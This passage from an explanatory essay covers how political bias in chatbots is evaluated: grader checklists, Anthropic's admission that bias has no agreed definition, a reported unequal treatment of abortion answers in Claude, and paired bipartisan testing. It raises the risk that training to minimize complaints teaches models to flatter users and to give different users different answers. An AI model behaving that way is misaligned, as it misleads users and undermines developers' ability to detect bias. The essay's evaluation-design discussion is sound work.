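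Checklists also depend on choices that nobody can prove correct. Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It says that if both answers in a pair needed words like "although" in the same position, models would rarely pass. A grader that compared only length would miss persuasive wording. Anthropic settled on something in between, which seems sensible, but a company could also choose criteria that happen to suit its own model. Readers don't have that conflict of interest, and they can react to a phrase that no one thought to put on the list, like the participant who objected to "deeply difficult to defend".

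Users see only their own conversations, so none of them could have noticed the unequal treatment that Timoneda found in Claude's answers on abortion. People also rate one-sided answers as fair when they agree with them, and a warning about a company can change their opinion of a chatbot even when the chatbot hasn't changed. A company that trained its models to minimize complaints of bias could easily teach them to flatter users.

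Asking both sides about the same answer removes much of that danger, because an answer that flatters conservatives will lose approval among liberals. Even when both sides approve, researchers need paired tests to find out whether the model gives different users different answers, and fact-checking to catch errors that neither side notices.

When tests of the text conflict with users' judgments, the pattern of complaints can help a developer decide which to trust. If a grader passes an answer but liberals and conservatives both say it favors liberals, the grader's checklist is probably incomplete, and the developer should rewrite the answer. If only one side objects, and it objects to a well-established fact, the developer should check the fact and keep it if it holds up.
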